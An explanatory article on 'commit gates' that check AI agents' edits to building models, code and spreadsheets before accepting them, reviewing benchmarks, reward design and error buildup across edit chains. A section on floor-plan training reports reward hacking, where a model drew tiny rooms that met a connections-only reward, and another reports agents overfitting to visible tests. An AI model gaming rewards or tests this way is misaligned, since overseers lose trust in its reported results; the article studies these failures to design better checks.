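When a maintainer declines a patch, the project keeps its old code. When an agent writes directly into a building model or a workbook, no one can reject the edit before it takes effect. With a *commit gate*, the agent edits a copy, which replaces the original only if it passes the required checks.

### The procedure

1. Save the current version under a number and make a copy.
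2. Before editing, write the specification: the target, the requested change, the parts that may change, and the rule for each dependent. Run the checks on the original and record what already fails.
3. Edit the copy until the whole change is in place, including the dependents.
4. Check the copy, cheapest checks first: loading and rebuilding, the requested change and its dependents, unrequested changes, tests, and finally domain rules such as clashes, building regulations and structural strength.
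5. Compare the results with those from step 2. Reject the copy if the requested change is missing, if a check fails that used to pass, or if an old failure has got worse.
6. If the copy passes and nobody has changed the original in the meantime, make it the current version. Otherwise repair it and return to step 4. After a set number of attempts, discard it and report the failed checks.

IfcGym, the sandbox that Zhang and colleagues built for their building-model agents, handles the copying and saving. Each time the agent runs code, IfcGym loads the last committed version of the building. If Mₖ is that version and c is the agent's code, then

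next version = c(Mₖ) if c calls `commit()`, and Mₖ if it doesn't

IfcGym discards any changes the agent doesn't commit, so the agent can experiment freely. Each commit creates a numbered snapshot that the agent or a person can return to.

IfcGym accepts whatever the agent commits, and the four checkers normally run only after the agent has finished. The last snapshot counts even if the agent has run out of tool calls. If the agent commits a moved partition and runs out of calls before updating the two rooms it separates, the final building contains a locally correct edit and two wrong rooms. A check that decides whether to accept an edit should therefore apply to the whole edit rather than to each step, because a wall and its rooms are bound to be inconsistent partway through.

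Zhang and colleagues suggest that the four checkers could decide whether a design program accepts an edit. They haven't tested such a gate, but they did show an agent the checkers' verdicts after every step. Strict success was 87.3% with the verdicts and 86.8% without them, a difference well within the margin of error. The agent had already trained on the same checks, so it may have had little left to learn from the verdicts. A gate would still have blocked the failed edits.

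Quick checks go first because a rejection saves the time every later check would take. Suppose a clash check takes 1 minute and rejects 20% of edits, while a structural simulation takes 30 minutes and rejects 5%. Checking clashes first takes an average of 1 + 0.8 × 30 = 25 minutes per edit, while the reverse order takes 30 + 0.95 × 1, or about 31 minutes. If checks fail independently, the fastest order is by time divided by the chance of rejection, lowest first. However, running all the quick checks even after one fails can be better, because an agent that sees their failures together is less likely to fix one fault by causing another.

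Step 5 compares the two versions because real files usually contain faults already. If a building has 400 clashes, a gate that allows none would reject every edit. The gate has to compare the lists of clashes pair by pair, because an edit that removes one clash and adds another leaves the total at 400. Measured limits also need the rule about old failures getting worse. If the client's minimum is 11 square metres and a room already has 10.8, shrinking it to 10.5 worsens an old failure without adding a new one.

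### What each layer catches and misses

| Layer | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and rebuild | A file that won't load, a shape that won't build | A valid wall in the wrong place |
| Dependency rules | A room that didn't follow its wall | A dependent that nobody listed |
| Comparison for unrequested changes | Damage to parts outside the allowed set | Damage to parts inside it |
| Tests | A caller that no longer works | Behaviour that no test covers |
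| Clash detection | Parts that overlap | Gaps, and pairs of parts that the filter skips |
| Structural simulation | A part too weak for the loads entered | A load that nobody entered |
| Building regulations | A room or parking space below the legal size | Rules that nobody has turned into a program |

Some of these checks cover less than their names suggest. The format check in IfcGym tests the types and number of values in each record, but it doesn't evaluate the IFC schema's logical rules. A structural simulation would have passed the flange described earlier because its stress was far below the limit, even though its bolt holes had moved.

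One layer can also catch an error that another misses. The dependency rule for joined walls accepts the overlapping eastern wall ends in the partition example, but a clash check can find them, depending on its filter. When Kuklev, who wrote *A Building as a Repository*, ran clash detection on a small test model, the default filter reported a duct passing through two walls, but the places where walls met appeared only when the program compared all pairs.

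After an edit, the agent can skip checks on parts that didn't change and don't depend, directly or indirectly, on anything that did. Lin and colleagues proved that this is safe as long as the dependency graph is complete. Since graphs are often missing a dependency, it is still worth running every check from time to time.

### Turning a building code into checks

Building codes contain many global constraints, but they are written for people. According to *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026), the main bottleneck in automatic compliance checking is converting those rules into a form a program can use.

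*ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write programs that check building designs against rules. The team, from a Singapore government agency, took ten rules from real codes of practice. For each rule, an expert writes out the logic in plain steps and labels the relevant objects in a sample building. One agent plans the program, another writes it, and a third runs it on the sample and reports where its labels differ from the expert's. The agents repeat this for up to 30 rounds. The finished program then labels objects in a second building that the agents haven't seen.

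The labels are pass, fail, not applicable, alert (someone has modelled the object wrongly) and manual check (a person has to decide). The score is

objects that the program and the expert label the same ÷ objects that either of them labels

so a program loses marks for an object it overlooks as well as for one it labels wrongly. With GPT-5.5, the programs scored 97.6% at an average cost of $4.59 per rule. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 95.4% for $1.20, and a model small enough to run on a desktop machine scored 55.6%.

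Even at 97.6%, about one object in 40 is wrong or missing, although some cases in the second building were deliberately unusual. The published scores also use the best version from each run, and an agent on a real project wouldn't know which version that was. The costs don't include the expert's time.

One of the ten rules requires a parking space to be at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long, which is hard to check automatically. A program can read the recorded width, but that may be out of date. It can measure the outline, but some designers draw a space as separate lines that don't enclose an area. It can fit the smallest rectangle around the lines, but this gives the wrong size for a skewed space. None of the four methods that Anand and colleagues compare can account for a column that narrows the usable width. Their expert's logic sends any space 10 m or longer to a person, because a space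 that long is more likely to be a modelling mistake than a real parking space.

ARCHER handles each rule separately and doesn't check for contradictions between them. As with the three pipes, it might be possible to satisfy each rule on its own but not all of them in one design. The agent would then keep failing one check or another without learning why.

A checker also has to determine which rules apply and whether it has the data to test them. KIR, the system in *A Building as a Repository*, flags a 2.4 m room where the minimum is 2.5 m and passes it where the minimum is 2.286 m. On a demonstration house, KIR could evaluate only 7 of its 20 rules about habitable rooms. It listed the other 13 as not evaluated, with a reason for each, whereas a checker that counted them as passes would have reported no violations.

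### Where the specification comes from

Step 2 is the hardest part of the procedure. Every task in IfcEditBench comes with a specification, but a client who writes "move the partition half a metre east" supplies only the target and the intended change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to convert such a request into a specification before their checkers could control edits.

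An agent can identify the dependents from the relationships in the file, add any that the geometry suggests, and treat everything else as protected. Where the file leaves a choice open, such as whether to keep the opening when a door is deleted, the agent should ask. It should write all this down before it edits, because a rule written afterwards may only describe what the agent did.

The agent can then test the specification. Zhang and colleagues accept a benchmark task only if a scripted correct solution passes all four checkers and a deliberately wrong one fails. An agent could similarly try a deliberately wrong edit on a scratch copy, moving only the partition. If that edit passes, the specification doesn't cover the rooms.

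Other constraints apply to every edit, so someone can write them down once. Many code repositories now contain instruction files that tell agents, for example, which commands to avoid and which modules may use each other. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns these files into checks. A rule against a command becomes a wrapper that blocks it. A rule that the user interface must not import from the database layer becomes a search through the graph of imports. If a rule needs judgement, a language model assesses the change and can only issue a warning.

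ContextCov produced 788 checks from instruction files for 12 Python projects. The checks flagged 5,435 places in the existing code, and 83% of a sample of 384 flags were real violations. Sharma then had an agent running GPT-5.2 try to fix 300 issues in these projects.

| | Instruction file only | With review by a language model | With ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with no detected violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
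| Issues resolved | 159 | 157 | 172 |
| Average time spent producing feedback | None | 134 seconds | 28 seconds |

The compliance figures favour ContextCov because it provided both the feedback and the test. They show that an agent can satisfy the checks once it sees them, but not how many of the developers' rules the checks missed. The 50.3% may reflect a different standard, because Sharma reports the same count, 151 of 300, for the patches that the reviewing model itself considered clean.

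The increase in resolved issues is better evidence, since it was measured with the projects' own tests. With ContextCov, the agent fixed 22 issues that it had failed to fix with the instruction file alone, and failed on 9 that it had fixed before (p = 0.031). Extra attempts don't explain this, because the agent with the language-model reviewer could also revise its work up to five times.

A language model wrote the instruction files in this experiment by summarising each project's existing documentation, so files that people write may be vaguer. ContextCov interprets vague rules strictly. For example, if a rule requires the package manager pnpm, ContextCov blocks three competing package managers everywhere, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Standing rules also don't specify which parts a particular edit may touch.

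### Building the checks into the format

In KIR, agents write the building as a program, which KIR translates into code for Revit. With each proposed change, the agent must list the objects and fields that the change may alter, and KIR rejects the proposal if it alters anything else. This is the preservation condition, except that the agent supplies the allowed set. A reviewer can read the list before the edit takes effect and notice if the list for a request about one partition covers the whole storey.

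KIR also reports in advance which conditions it won't check. Its 77 operations that change a model come with 377 conditions, and it marks 38 of them as exempt, unchecked or qualified. For example, it doesn't check the rooms beside a moved wall, because it has no index for looking up rooms by wall. It would therefore miss the two outdated rooms in the partition example, but the user would know before making the edit that such rooms aren't checked.

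A check can also be worthless because it can never fail. One of KIR's wall checks only read back a value KIR had just written. Kuklev now runs a test that rejects such checks unless they are on a short list of exceptions.

Before KIR writes to Revit, it checks that the open document is the one it planned for and that the objects it needs still exist. If the connection fails while Revit is saving, KIR records the result as unconfirmed and requires someone to look at the model before trying again. If an agent instead assumed the save had failed and repeated the command, it could build the same wall twice.

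Kuklev tested KIR on 42 small programs, most of them deliberately faulty. KIR accepted three that had real defects. In two of these, the value 3.0 almost certainly meant metres, but KIR read it as millimetres, so one produced a wall 3 mm high. Kuklev has designed an experiment to compare agents that use KIR with agents that write Revit code directly, but hasn't run it, so there is no evidence yet that the format makes agents more reliable.

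### Repairing the part that failed

When a gate rejects a copy, the agent can start again or repair what it has. *ALAS* (Geng and Chang, 2025) tries the smallest repair first. It selects the parts the fault affects, changes only those, and has a separate validator check the result. If the repair passes, ALAS saves a new version; otherwise it widens the area under repair or, when that would take too much work, recalculates everything.

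ALAS was tested on factory schedules, where each job must pass through several machines in order. In one example, five jobs on three machines would finish at time 19, but one machine breaks down from time 5 to time 8. ALAS delays the operations that depend on it, reorders a few others, and finishes at time 22, so the delay is no longer than the breakdown.

Geng and Chang report a success rate of 83.7% for ALAS, compared with 68.9% for GPT-4o alone. However, for ALAS they took the best version on each of five problem sets and averaged the five results, while for GPT-4o they averaged over all problems. Averaged over all problems, ALAS would score about 78%, still with the best version chosen for each set. When ALAS itself used GPT-4o, its success rate was 66.7%, slightly lower than that of GPT-4o alone.

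Tests that removed parts of the system are more encouraging. ALAS with GPT-4o scored 98.1% on a measure of how often schedules were optimal, compared with 45.4% without local repair and 25.4% without the validator.

A schedule is an easy case for local repair because all its constraints are written down. In a building, a small repair can push a total elsewhere in the design over its limit, so the check before accepting an edit has to cover every global constraint that depends on the repaired parts.

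Rolling back to a snapshot restores a file but doesn't cancel a window the agent ordered for the new opening. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies an older database technique to work that agents commit in separate steps, pairing each step with an action that compensates for it. For the window, that would mean cancelling the order. If a step has no such action, the agent should wait to take it until the whole edit has passed the gate.

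### How much a passed test suite proves

For code, the check before accepting an edit usually relies on tests. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits 33 studies of how researchers judge patches. One of them, PatchDiff, examined 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests instead of only the benchmark's selection, 68 of the patches failed.

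They also ran each patch and the developers' fix on newly generated inputs, and 260 patches behaved differently from the fix. Of those, 45 were among the 68, so each method found faults that the other missed. A patch can behave differently from the fix and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but they couldn't decide about the other 51. Between 29% and 95% of the inspected patches were therefore wrong.

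Tests become less informative once an agent has used them to revise its work. Another study in the audit generated tests for 449 tasks, let two models revise their patches until the patches passed those tests, and then ran hidden tests on the patches.

| | Passed the generated tests | Of these, also passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before revising | 229 | 179 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revising | 251 | 187 |
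| GPT-4o, before revising | 176 | 118 |
| GPT-4o, after revising | 198 | 127 |

For each model, revision produced 22 more patches that passed the generated tests, but only 8 or 9 more that also passed the hidden ones. Both models are old, and newer ones probably misread fewer tasks. It is still sensible to keep some checks hidden until the agent has finished, because if it learns the results and tries again, those checks guide its work too.

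Adding stricter tests can block good work. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that the new tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the project developers' own fix. In a comparison of ten older repair tools, a filter meant to remove wrong patches reduced the number of correct top-ranked patches from 176 to 127. The checker can also be faulty. Correcting how one program read the test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many correct patches a check rejects and how many cases remain undecided, along with the faults it finds.

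### Proof instead of tests

A formal proof covers every input that the proved statement describes, not just the particular inputs that a test tries. It is written in a language that a small program can check line by line. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that formal proof suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The checker works as a commit gate that an agent can hardly get around.

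The obstacle to formal verification has been the labour it requires. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (Dafny, 2025). Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. Dafny, a programming language for writing verified code, automates much of the proof, but programmers still often have to add logical annotations to guide it. Its developers have proposed dafny-annotator, a tool that uses language models and search to add these annotations automatically.

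A proof covers only the stated property. In the web shop that switched from euros to cents, an agent could prove that the new function never crashes, but the customer would still get a bill for €1,999. Someone has to think to specify that the invoice must equal the order's total.

Simple geometric constraints also allow proofs. The earlier calculation of how far the partition can move before the east room is too small covers every possible move, whereas measuring the room after one edit checks only that edit. But the calculation assumes that the model shows all the walls in their real positions, and a proof about the model can't establish that.

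### What checking costs and what people still decide

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that, without intervention, coding agents followed only 6.2 to 13.6% of their editing turns with a recognisable check before they edited again or stopped. Refusing to let an agent finish and telling it to keep working raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, but cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as an ordinary run. Review by a separate model gave similar or larger gains for at most 1.25 times the cost.

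Those refusals didn't depend on a failed check, and the agent had to decide what to recheck. A program that compares two versions of a building needs no language model and can run on every edit. Slow simulations and expert review make sense only for edits that could affect their results. Changing a door's colour doesn't need a structural analysis, but moving a wall might if the file doesn't record whether the wall carries load.

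Kuklev wants the person who signs off a building to see, for each element, who chose its values and why, which checks ran, and what remains unknown. For the partition, that record would show nine updated objects, no new clashes, an east room of 10.5 square metres against a minimum of 11, and an unknown load. An engineer would then have to find out what the wall supports, and the client would have to choose between moving the partition half a metre and meeting the minimum area.

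## Training agents on checks of the whole design

The program that rejects a bad edit can also help train the agent that made it. The four checkers from Zhang and colleagues grade an edited building without a reference answer, so a computer can score thousands of practice edits. Zhang and colleagues used the checkers to train small open models into agents they call IfcEdit. Each model first imitates a stronger model's successful edits, then practises and learns from its own results.

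### Making the practice tasks

Training an agent requires many buildings whose dependencies are recorded. Zhang and colleagues generated them from CubiCasa5K, a public collection of floor plans, by adding walls, doors, rooms and the relationships between them. They varied the units, IFC version and geometry to imitate real exports. The training examples came from 3,059 of these synthetic buildings.

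Each task starts from one of 284 templates, such as moving a wall that bounds rooms. A program picks a building and a wall, reads from the file which elements depend on that wall, and writes the hidden specification. It then confirms that every identifier exists and that the instruction fits only one target.

The next step is the test described earlier, which uses one scripted correct solution and one deliberately wrong one. If the correct solution fails, the specification or a checker is faulty, and if the wrong one passes, the checks are too lax. But one wrong solution tests for only one kind of error. For example, a script that leaves a joined wall behind would expose a missing rule for joined walls, but it wouldn't expose a rule that lets walls overlap.

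Kimi K3 then rewords the instruction, sometimes as a terse engineering request and sometimes as a detailed message from a client. A program rejects the new wording if it changes a number, a unit or an identifier, or replaces one direction with another, such as left with right.

### Imitating a stronger model

Kimi K3 was also the teacher. It received a recipe of about 12,000 characters with step-by-step procedures, such as how to update the touching wall ends, room outlines and space boundaries when moving a wall. It had 40 rounds of tool calls and wasn't given the checkers' results.

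Of the teacher's 24,276 attempts, 95.8% passed all four checkers. Zhang and colleagues discarded the failures, duplicates and overlong records, and set some of the rest aside for validation. That left 19,141 training episodes, each a full record of the teacher's reasoning, code and results.

The student, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and code. Its prompt did not include the recipe, so it had to learn the procedures from the examples.

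### Learning from eight attempts

In the second stage, the student attempts each task eight times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 for strict success and 0 for anything else. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and A is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a negative one. It also limits how much each update can change the model.

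Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so

- each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73
- each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

An attempt that moves the wall correctly but leaves a room behind gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as one that does nothing. Successes count for more when they are rare, so if only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65.

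If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the student try each candidate task four times before training. They dropped the tasks it solved every time and limited those it never solved to a fifth of the pool. This left 5,895 tasks, only 372 of them from the two hardest tiers. During training, they also replaced any group in which all eight attempts had the same result.

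### Results on real buildings

Zhang and colleagues tested the students on IfcEditBench, where tier 2 tasks require rooms to adjust when a wall is moved and tier 3 tasks require joined walls to adjust too.

| Model | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, after imitation | 86.5% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 79.15% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 89.0% | 86.5% | 82.0% | 89.0% | 86.78% |
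| 27B, after imitation | 91.1% | 86.9% | 93.0% | 96.0% | 88.29% |
| 27B, after reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 91.76% |

The 9B model started at 16.08%, so most of its improvement came from imitation. Before training, it usually left the file unchanged. After both stages, it did so in 4.4% of tasks.

Training also nearly eliminated edits that are correct at the target but fail elsewhere. The 9B model made such edits in 1.8% of tasks after imitation and 0.6% after reinforcement learning, compared with 3.8% for Kimi K3. As before, these figures are the intent rate minus the strict success rate.

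After training by imitation alone, the 27B student beat its teacher, Kimi K3, on wall moves, scoring 93% and 96% at the two hardest tiers compared with 74% and 70%. The recipe is a likely reason. Kimi K3 had it when writing the demonstrations but was tested under the students' conditions, without the recipe and with half as many rounds. A fairer comparison would also give Kimi K3 the recipe during the test. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn a written procedure by imitation and then follow it without being given the text.

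Instructions that combine several changes remained difficult. The fully trained 27B model passed 65.9% of them, fewer than Kimi K3's 74.1%.

The students also improved on the two benchmarks that other researchers designed, though by less. Training raised the 27B model's score from 35.3 to 56.9 on BIM-Edit and from 52.7 to 63.8 on BIBIMBAP. The trained model passed 97.3% of deletions in IfcEditBench but scored only 30.0% on those in BIBIMBAP, up from 26.7% before training. BIBIMBAP has only 15 deletion tasks, but the gap between the two benchmarks is too large to be explained by bad luck on a few tasks.

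### Which parts of the training mattered

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the dependency and preservation checks helped by repeating the 9B model's reinforcement learning with a reward for validity and intent alone. The table shows how this agent's scores differed from those of the agent trained on all four checks.

| Test | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IfcEditBench | −4.83 | −6.65 to −3.10 |
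| BIM-Edit | −3.06 | −4.89 to −1.29 |
| BIBIMBAP | +3.25 | −0.25 to +7.42 |

IfcEditBench grades the two conditions that the smaller reward left out, so the loss there is unsurprising. The loss on BIM-Edit is better evidence that the full reward helps, although Zhang and colleagues scored it with their rebuilt version of the official scoring program.

The BIBIMBAP result is in the opposite direction but isn't clearly different from zero. The benchmark has only 100 tasks, and the 27B model's score on it ranged from 57.25 to 65.83 between versions saved during reinforcement learning, with no steady trend. Each reward also had only one training run, and the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

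The gains from adding more demonstrations soon shrank. A 9B model trained to imitate a quarter of the episodes reached 75.38%, compared with 78.39% for half the episodes and 79.15% for the full set.

Showing the final 9B agent the checkers' verdicts during the test made no clear difference. Doubling its limit from 20 to 40 rounds barely changed its score, which went from 86.78% to 86.38%.

### What the scores leave open

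The test reused the students' training task templates in new buildings, so the 27B model's 100% at tier 2 shows that it can reliably make a familiar kind of wall move in unfamiliar buildings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested unseen templates, and the deletion scores on BIBIMBAP are a reason for caution.

They also wrote the rules for training and grading, so a gap in a rule affects both. An agent that left overlapping wall ends or outdated room areas, as in the partition example, would earn the full reward and pass the test, so more training on these rules wouldn't correct either error.

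The only outside check on the rules came from the practitioner who agreed with the checkers in 19 of the 21 cases that could be judged. The checkers had passed the edit in ten of those 21 cases, and the practitioner accepted nine of the ten. In the other case, a new door was supposed to go in "the wall on your right" after entering a room, and the practitioner thought it was in the wrong wall. With only ten cases, the true share of passed edits that an expert would accept could be from about 55% to nearly 100%.

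### When the reward leaves something out

In *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Lara, Milios and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to draw floor plans from a list of rooms, their areas and the connections between them. At first, they rewarded only correct connections. The model learned to draw tiny rooms that were connected as requested but did not have the requested areas. This is *reward hacking*, where a model scores well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

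Lara and colleagues then gave a reward of zero to any plan with overlapping rooms or an invalid format. For the other plans, the reward is

reward = ½ × connections + ½ × max(0, 1 − |T − T*| / T*)

where "connections" is a score from 0 to 1, T is the plan's total area and T* is the requested total. They applied this reward after a first stage of imitation. The table gives the results for plans with eight rooms, using the best of ten attempts at each.

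| | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with overlapping rooms | 37% | 13% |
| Average connection mistakes per plan | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Average error in a room's area | 8% | 10% |

Overlaps and connections, the two reward conditions that the table measures, improved a lot. The areas of individual rooms, which the reward didn't cover, got slightly worse, and the same happened with plans of five, six and seven rooms. The reward checks only the total area, so a plan that swaps the areas of a 12-square-metre bedroom and a 4-square-metre bathroom isn't penalised. Lara and colleagues also note that their reward doesn't cover escape routes, daylight, structure or building codes.

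A format check can also give a false impression of quality. *Ishigaki-IDS* (Kanazawa, Ando and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write files that list the information a building model must contain. Passing an official validator made up 20% of the reward and matching the required content made up 80%, but a draft that failed the validator got no credit for content. The 8B model's drafts passed the validator 65.1% of the time, but their average content score was 0.282 out of 1. That average counts failed drafts as zero, so the drafts that passed scored about 0.43 on average and often listed the wrong requirements.

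### When a model does the judging

If nobody has written a checker, another model can judge the result. *TOOLCAD* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to build CAD parts from text by calling tools in FreeCAD. A fine-tuned language model read the record of each attempt to judge whether it succeeded. Agents also received rewards for correct formatting and for each tool call that ran successfully.

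The judge was right in 82.7% of test cases, but in only 65.2% of those with five or more solid pieces to build. Under a pass-or-fail reward, if eight attempts all fail but the judge wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the model becomes more likely to repeat the failure.

Reinforcement learning still raised the success rate from 41.2% after imitation to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B, and from 43.7% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. The share of Qwen3-8B's results that a program couldn't convert for measurement, which doesn't depend on the judge, fell from 16.1% to 1.8%. But the method succeeded on 87.2% of single-piece designs and only 29.7% of those with five or more pieces, where the judge was also least reliable.

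When Gong and colleagues removed the credit for individual tool calls, training became much less effective, because a single verdict at the end gave the agent too little guidance. However, a tool call can earn this credit by running without an error, even if it makes a cut in the wrong place. The agents built every part from scratch, so the results don't show whether they would preserve an existing design.

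### When every attempt gets the same reward

*Embodied CAD* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from reinforcement learning. Its model picks the next operation in building an assembly, such as placing a guide post, and ordinary code works out the coordinates. The model picked exactly the right operation 93.1% of the time after imitation learning and 93.2% after reinforcement learning.

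Training skipped 68.3% of the updates. Liu and colleagues explain that in many groups, every candidate was readable and executable and earned the same reward, so there was nothing to compare. A model that is already right 93% of the time also makes few mistakes to learn from, since four independent attempts would all be right about 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing tasks that their student solved only some of the time.

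Partial credit is another way to get different rewards within a group. Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *SheetAlign*, trained a spreadsheet agent with

reward for correctness = 0.75 × F + 0.25 × H

where H is 1 if the whole task is correct and 0 otherwise. F is the F1 score of the edits, which combines the share of the agent's edits that are correct with the share of the required edits it completed. Suppose a task needs ten edits and the agent makes twelve, nine of them correct. Then F is about 0.82 and the reward is 0.61, whereas strict success would give zero. The three unneeded or wrong edits lower the reward, so it discourages careless changes to other cells.

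With partial credit, the agent can learn from a group in which every attempt fails. But the best failed attempt then gets a positive advantage, even if it moved a wall without updating the rooms. Rewarding only complete success avoids this, but the agent then learns only if it sometimes gets everything right.

The spreadsheet results don't settle which approach is better. Better instructions and workbook inspection raised the score of Wang and colleagues' agent from 13.5% to 29.2% on the original SpreadsheetBench, and training then raised it only to 30.4%. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) used a reward based on the final workbook and reports an increase from 12.0% to 23.4% for the same 4B model. But according to Wang and colleagues, better tools had brought that agent to 19.3% before training. Training therefore added about 1 point for the first agent and 4 for the second, but the agents used different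 tools and had different scores before training.

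## Errors that build up over many edits

Each edit to a design starts from the result of the last one. Suppose an agent moves the partition half a metre east but leaves both rooms at their old size. The next request is to order flooring for the west room, so the agent reads the recorded area and orders 12 square metres instead of 13.5. The third request is for the total cost of flooring, and the agent adds correctly but uses the wrong quantities. If someone later fixes the room's outline, the order and the total will still be wrong. The second and third edits would pass a check against the model, because they agree with the area recorded there.

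Even when edits don't affect one another, small failure rates add up. If each edit independently succeeds 96% of the time, the chance that twenty in a row succeed is 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44. At 99% per edit, it is 0.82.

A broken design may also make the next edit harder. If the failure rate doubles from 4% to 8% once an edit has failed, the chance that all twenty edits succeed is still 44%, because the higher rate applies only after a failure. But the expected number of failed edits rises from 0.8 to about 1.04. A low rate of long series in which every edit succeeds therefore doesn't show that one error leads to another. Testing that requires comparing edits made on broken designs with edits made on working ones.

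### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) makes that comparison for code. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request covers a stretch of history in which developers changed both the code and its tests. A language model writes the instructions from the new tests, which the agent never sees. Cuadron and Gupta kept a chain only if the developers' own changes passed every hidden test at every step.

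The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation. It receives the instructions and the code left from the previous request, makes its changes, runs any tests it chooses and submits. A grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent doesn't learn the result or that it is working on a chain, and the next request follows whether or not the code works. About 73% of the requests after the first depend on something an earlier request introduced. The longest line of these dependencies in a typical chain has 6 links, out of a possible 19.

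Ten models attempted every chain eight times. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. The third column also requires that each request passed when the agent submitted it and that no passing test broke along the way.

| Model | Chains completed | Completed with no failure on the way | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
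| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

On average, agents completed 51% of the chains, compared with 95% of requests taken one at a time. Compounding alone would predict a larger drop over twenty requests, to about 36% (0.95²⁰). Cuadron and Gupta report a failure rate of 3 to 6% per request, which doesn't fall as a chain goes on. Over twenty requests, those rates would leave between 29 and 54% of chains without a failure, close to the range in the third column. The completion rates are 10 to 15 points higher because agents sometimes repair an earlier failure before the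 chain ends.

Some chains are much harder than others. On the models' first attempts, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten models and another 16% by none. If the models had failed independently, you would expect fewer than one such chain.

The regression rates are for whole chains of requests. If regressions were independent and equally likely at each request, Claude Opus 5.5's 22.9% would mean about 1.3% per request, and Kimi K3's 42.8% about 2.8%. Those per-request rates are similar to the share of single bug fixes by Claude Code and Codex that left more tests failing. An agent can therefore look safe on any one patch and still break something in a third of its chains. The broken test is usually for a request the same agent handled earlier.

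### Agent-written code and unchecked code

A later request might fail because agents write code that is hard to build on, or because the code is already broken. To separate the two, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project that both passed every hidden test. The developers had written one version, and the agent had written the other, retrying each request until it passed. Across eleven models, agents did 1 point worse on average on their own code, ranging from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so who wrote the code makes little difference once it works.

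The researchers then gave agents the next request on code where the agent had just failed without noticing. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so that earlier failures weren't counted twice. The failure rate rose by 18 percentage points on average, nearly tripling. Part of the rise occurred because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. But when agents attempted the same requests on the developers' code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on the broken code.

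The next table averages the ten models' results by how many earlier requests were still failing.

| Earlier requests still failing | Next request fails |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 17.6% |
| 3 or more | 26.4% |

A single failure roughly doubles the risk. These averages don't hold the request fixed, so the higher rates further down the table partly reflect difficult projects where agents fail repeatedly.

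Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agents' own. Across five coding systems and two models, the share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents built on their own code. In one sequence, an agent failed the first task's hidden tests because it split a text into lines incorrectly. It reused the faulty logic in the second task and failed that too, but it solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

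When all earlier tests also had to pass, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own. Some of this wider gap is automatic, because an agent that inherits failing tests gets credit only if it repairs them without being asked. In 68% of cases, the code the agent started from already failed earlier tests, and only 1.9% of those runs ended with every test passing.

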